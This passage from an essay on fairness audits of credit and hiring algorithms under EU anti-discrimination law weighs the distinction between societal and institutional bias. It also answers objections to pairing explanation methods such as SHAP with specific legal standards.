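The distinction is harder to use for assigning legal responsibility, because an accurate statistic about a group does not generally entitle a company to treat each member of that group less favourably. Svea Ekonomi's scoring reflected a real difference, since men defaulted more often than women. That looks like societal bias under the framework's definitions, but the tribunal treated the company's use of the difference as direct discrimination and ordered it to stop. The EU's ban on sex-based insurance pricing likewise prevents insurers from charging men and women different prices, even when the statistics behind those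 prices are accurate.

The credit example raises a similar problem for indirect discrimination. Fahimi and colleagues say using the real estate loan does not break the law because the loan correlates strongly with financial reliability. But EU law covers sex discrimination in lending, and if using the loan put women at a particular disadvantage, the bank would have to show that this use was appropriate and necessary. A less harmful indicator might predict repayment just as well. Although the inequality has a historical cause outside the bank, the bank chose to use an indicator that reflects it.

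Fahimi and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. One could say that the hiring data accurately reflect a labour market shaped by sexism, which would make the bias societal. They also accept that finding societal bias can justify action against the institution, including a decision not to use the system. The framework is therefore best used to investigate causes and possible remedies. A court or regulator must then decide what the firm is responsible for.

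### Objections to matching explanations with laws

Some researchers would drop explanations from fairness audits and measure only outcomes. The DUO and Facebook cases support this approach, because statistics or experiments revealed the disparities without an explanation of either algorithm. Outsiders can also check approval rates more easily than explanations, and auditors don't have to choose among versions of SHAP.

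An audit can rely on approval rates when the only question is whether outcomes differ. But approval rates alone would not reveal that Model B refuses some applicants because of their group, or explain why the lender refused a particular applicant. An audit limited to outcomes could therefore wrongly clear a model that violates a ban on direct discrimination.

Others doubt that anyone can match methods to laws in advance. Goethals, Martens and Calders argue in *Explainability Methods to Detect and Measure Discrimination in Machine Learning Models* that no universal method is possible because the right one depends on each case's context. Wachter and colleagues' argument against fixed metrics in EU law supports a similar conclusion.

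That is a good reason not to turn the procedure into a formula with a pass mark. But some mismatches do not depend on context. For example, a zero score for group membership never establishes equal approval rates on its own. For mismatches that do depend on context, the procedure leaves the choices open and requires the auditor to record them, so that a claimant or court can dispute them.

The lenders that Black and colleagues studied had this kind of flexibility. Some used the lack of detailed guidance to try more effective methods, while others used it to do the minimum. Several participants wanted regulators to set a clear threshold. Requiring lenders to record the comparator, the admissible features and the alternatives considered would leave room for better methods and make it easier for a regulator to notice when a lender has tested the wrong thing.
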